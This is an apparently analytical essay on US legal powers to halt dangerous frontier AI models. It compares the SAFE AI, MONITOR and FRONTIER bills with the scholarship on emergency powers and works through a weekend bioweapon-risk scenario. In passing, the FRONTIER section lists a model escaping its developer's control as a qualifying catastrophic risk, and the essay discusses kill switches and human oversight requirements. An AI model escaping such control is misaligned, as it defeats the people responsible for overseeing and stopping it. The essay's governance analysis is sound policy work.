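The rising majorities would do little to restrain the government in the first weeks, when fear is greatest. The Senate passed the USA PATRIOT Act, for example, by 98 votes to 1. They would matter more for a measure that lasted years, like President Bush's warrantless surveillance, but only if the president asked Congress to approve it. Legislators would also need to see the evidence, since a senator who cannot read the classified tests of an AI model will find it hard to argue that the model is safe. As a partial solution, Ackerman proposed giving the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

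John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), compared two ways of providing for emergencies. In the Roman republic, the Senate could call for a dictator, the consuls appointed him, and he had to step down within six months. The people who recognised the emergency did not receive the powers. Many modern constitutions have similar provisions, but Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies rarely use them. Instead, they usually pass an ordinary law that gives the executive special powers. The courts and the legislature then keep working normally, but the powers can become permanent because nobody has to declare the emergency over. The American AI bills take this second approach.

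Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that law can do little to bind a president in an emergency. They say legislators hand over broad powers and judges defer because only the executive can act quickly and see the secret information. In their view, most of the restraint on presidents comes from elections and public opinion. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is good evidence for this view. Congress wanted to stop emergencies from lasting for decades, and the act let both houses cancel one by a vote. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress had to replace that vote with a resolution that the president can veto. Trump vetoed one in 2019, when Congress voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border. For more than 45 years, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

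In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments give back most of the powers they take in a crisis but keep some, because officials and businesses come to depend on them and the public gets used to them. American federal spending, for example, rose from under 10 per cent of GDP in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, and by 1948 had fallen to between 11 and 12 per cent. Officials also find new uses for old powers. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to control trade with wartime enemies.

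### Evidence from emergency constitutions

Nine out of ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they tested whether such provisions help governments cope. They scored constitutions on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gains. They compared deaths from natural disasters across countries, allowing for the severity of each disaster.

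Bjørnskov and Voigt were surprised to find that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, and that the harm was greater where it was easy to declare an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that some governments use a disaster as a pretext for increasing their power.

Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding counts against the idea that governments behave better simply because their emergency powers were written down beforehand. The details of the clause seem to matter a good deal, especially how hard it is to invoke. But countries that trust their executives with broad powers may also have worse hospitals or weaker building rules, and a statistical comparison cannot fully separate the effects of these from the effects of the clause. Bjørnskov and Voigt also studied constitutions, and the US Constitution says almost nothing about emergencies.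 A statute that gives one official power over one industry is much narrower than a state of emergency.

### Powers the president already has

An American president already has considerable power over AI companies. The Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used in June, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. A company challenging an order generally has to argue that the order was unconstitutional or that the department had no authority to issue it.

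The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. A leading AI developer has foreign customers, investors and suppliers, so an order could disrupt most of its business. But the act exempts information such as films and publications, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped Trump's ban on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers.

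The Defense Production Act, which officials used in 2020 to prioritize vaccine orders, is better suited to obtaining an AI model than to halting one. It also lets the government demand information from an industry, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. In February 2026, Pentagon officials threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms.

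These powers would not disappear if Congress created an AI regulator, because courts generally presume that a new law does not repeal an older one without saying so. A president who disliked the regulator's answer could look for another statute. Trump did this in February 2026. On the day the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 act did not allow his tariffs, he announced a new one under a 1974 trade law. The episode fits poorly with Posner and Vermeule's argument, since the president obeyed the Court and the 1974 law capped the new tariff at 15 per cent and 150 days. But the ruling came about a year after the first tariffs, and an AI company might not survive that long without its main product.

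### From licensing drugs to licensing models

Some of the first proposals for an AI regulator took the FDA as their model. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, whereas under a power to halt products, a product stays on sale until the regulator acts. Licensing therefore protects the public better when the regulator is slow or timid, but it can also hold back useful products for a long time. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after accepting the application, by which time an AI developer may have replaced its model more than once.

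OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, before political opinion turned against regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Advocates continued to support the idea. Zvi's *RTFB* describes a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that would also have given the administration emergency powers over imminent threats from AI. A Senate bill of September 2025 would have put the Energy Department in charge of a classified testing programme, which was to begin within 90 days, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, the programme would also have proposed ways of managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

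In July 2026 two House members introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would also let the government order a shutdown, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By September Senate negotiators were also working on a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

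### The three bills of late 2026

By early December Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The FRONTIER Act dates from July, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led it together. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would now override stronger state laws.

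| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What a model needs before release | To meet the government's safety standards | The government's approval | No binding federal safety standard |
| Who may halt a model | The commerce secretary | The government, through the new regulatory system | The commerce secretary |
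| Party support | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat, though a Republican co-led the first version |

SAFE AI is the most ambitious of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process for developers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

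SAFE AI would let the commerce secretary halt models almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the secretary would have no embedded evaluators to advise him on whether to use this power, and would depend on voluntary tests, the company's own warnings or the NSA. An early power to halt models is still better than none, since a dangerous model might appear within those 18 months. But the delay would recreate the situation of June 2026, when officials had a strong legal power and little independent knowledge to guide its use.

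### How an emergency order would work under FRONTIER

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model's development, sale or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in a particular way, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Ordinary misinformation or lost jobs would not qualify.

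In the most urgent cases, the secretary could issue a provisional order before anyone had completed a technical assessment. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if he explained in writing why there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to share all the information he had relied on and show that it justified the order.

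A final order could then last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times with a new written finding each time. Ackerman would have required a larger majority in Congress for each successive renewal. Under FRONTIER, Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days but would not have to approve it.

Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but no court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, unless the developer claimed a constitutional violation. A secretary could therefore shut down a model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend his evidence before a judge. The June ban lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended without ordinary judicial review.

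The secretary would have to consult his under secretary for AI security, though he could ignore the advice. The bill gives no security agency a right to be consulted, so the NSA would have nothing like the veto it once had over NIST's standards. It could still influence the decision if it had the best evidence. Reports to Congress could include a classified annex, and the published version of an order could omit details for national security reasons if the secretary justified the omissions. But the rule on sharing evidence with the developer makes no exception for classified material, so the secretary would have to show the developer any intelligence he relied on or find other evidence.

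FRONTIER also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use other laws to do so unless those laws expressly referred to the procedure. The sponsors' side interprets the clause just as broadly in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer could sue to stop an action taken outside the procedure. If the final version of FRONTIER keeps this clause, it would be the strongest protection in the three bills against a regulator being bypassed.

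The July text was weaker in other respects. It covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. With better methods, a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today might take half as many next year and fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous. The bill also excluded risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so the secretary could not halt a model over the military's lawful use of it.

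The July bill would have done little to establish the regulator itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill created the under secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, yet required that official to produce several sets of rules within 180 days. Licensing has a similar problem. In a commentary on OpenAI's governance proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. That favours SAFE AI's approach, if Congress funds the evaluators.

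### A dangerous model on a Friday night

Suppose testers find late on a Friday that a new model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. The developer's staff already use the model, and it is due to go on sale on Monday morning.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the independent testers would have to notify the commerce secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. That deadline would fall late on Monday, after the model had gone on sale, so it would matter a great deal whether they called him over the weekend. Once notified, the secretary could order the company that night to cancel the release and stop using the model internally.

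With SAFE AI fully in force, government evaluators inside the company should have tested the model before staff began using it. If they missed the problem, the secretary could still issue an emergency order by Monday. He would have the same power during the first 18 months, but he might not hear about the test unless the company or its testers chose to tell him.

Under MONITOR, the company could not release the model without approval, so officials who were still undecided on Monday could wait. They would need to act quickly only if they had already approved it. But requiring approval before release would not by itself stop the company's staff from using the model over the weekend.

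Under FRONTIER or SAFE AI, the president could tell the commerce secretary to issue the order or to leave the model alone, and could dismiss a secretary who refused, because commerce secretaries serve at the president's pleasure. That makes the president less likely to bypass the secretary formally, but only because he would already have so much influence over the decision.

If the president did prefer another route, export law would be the obvious choice. FRONTIER's exclusivity clause would forbid him to use it if his reason was the danger of a biological attack. If he instead said he wanted to keep the technology from China, a court would have to decide whether the catastrophic risk was still a substantial part of his reason. Hashim and colleagues mention no similar clause in SAFE AI or MONITOR. If neither has one, export controls would remain available alongside the new powers.

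A president could also claim that the Constitution let him ignore the clause. FISA had contained an exclusivity clause since 1978, and it did not stop Bush. But the targets of his surveillance did not know they were being watched, while a developer would know it had been ordered to withdraw its product and could go to court the next day. The clause would therefore be easier to enforce than FISA's, unless the developer chose to comply because it depended on the government's goodwill.

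### The danger of the power itself

This power carries risks even when civilians hold it. A commerce secretary could use it to punish a company that had angered the president or to help a competitor. Losing its whole product for 45 days would cost a developer with yearly sales of $30 billion about $3.7 billion in sales, even if the government later admitted its mistake. Higgs would also expect the power to outlast the danger that justified it, and Bjørnskov and Voigt's results give some reason to fear clauses that are easy to invoke. Dean Ball's worry about political interference applies here as much as it does to the NSA.

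Supporters can reply that the government already has a power of this kind, as the June ban showed, and that FRONTIER's procedure would at least require a written explanation, a time limit and a hearing. This reply is much weaker if the law leaves the old powers in place, because officials could then choose whichever power gave the company fewer rights. It works best for a bill with an exclusivity clause.

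Another answer is to have a judge decide. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, has circulated a draft bill that would limit the blocking of models to imminent risks of the same size as FRONTIER's. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model. Private evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay those evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on their findings.

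Requiring a judge's approval first need not be slow, because judges can issue urgent orders on weekends. But a judge who hears only from a frightened official with a technical report may approve almost anything, as critics said of the surveillance court. It would probably be better to let the secretary halt a model immediately and require a court to hear both sides within a few days. FRONTIER could adopt this by removing its bar on reviewing provisional orders.

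Clear triggers would help too. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that it is easier to authorise a shutdown than to establish what evidence should trigger one, who can act and whether anybody has tested the procedure. The July FRONTIER text would require the secretary to apply his department's published testing methods before issuing a final order, but only if he had published any. If a regulator and developers had agreed beforehand what counts as serious help with a biological weapon, it would be harder for the secretary to invent a danger or for a company to deny a real one. The regulator and developers could also rehearse a shutdown before an emergency to find out whether anyone answers the secretary's call.
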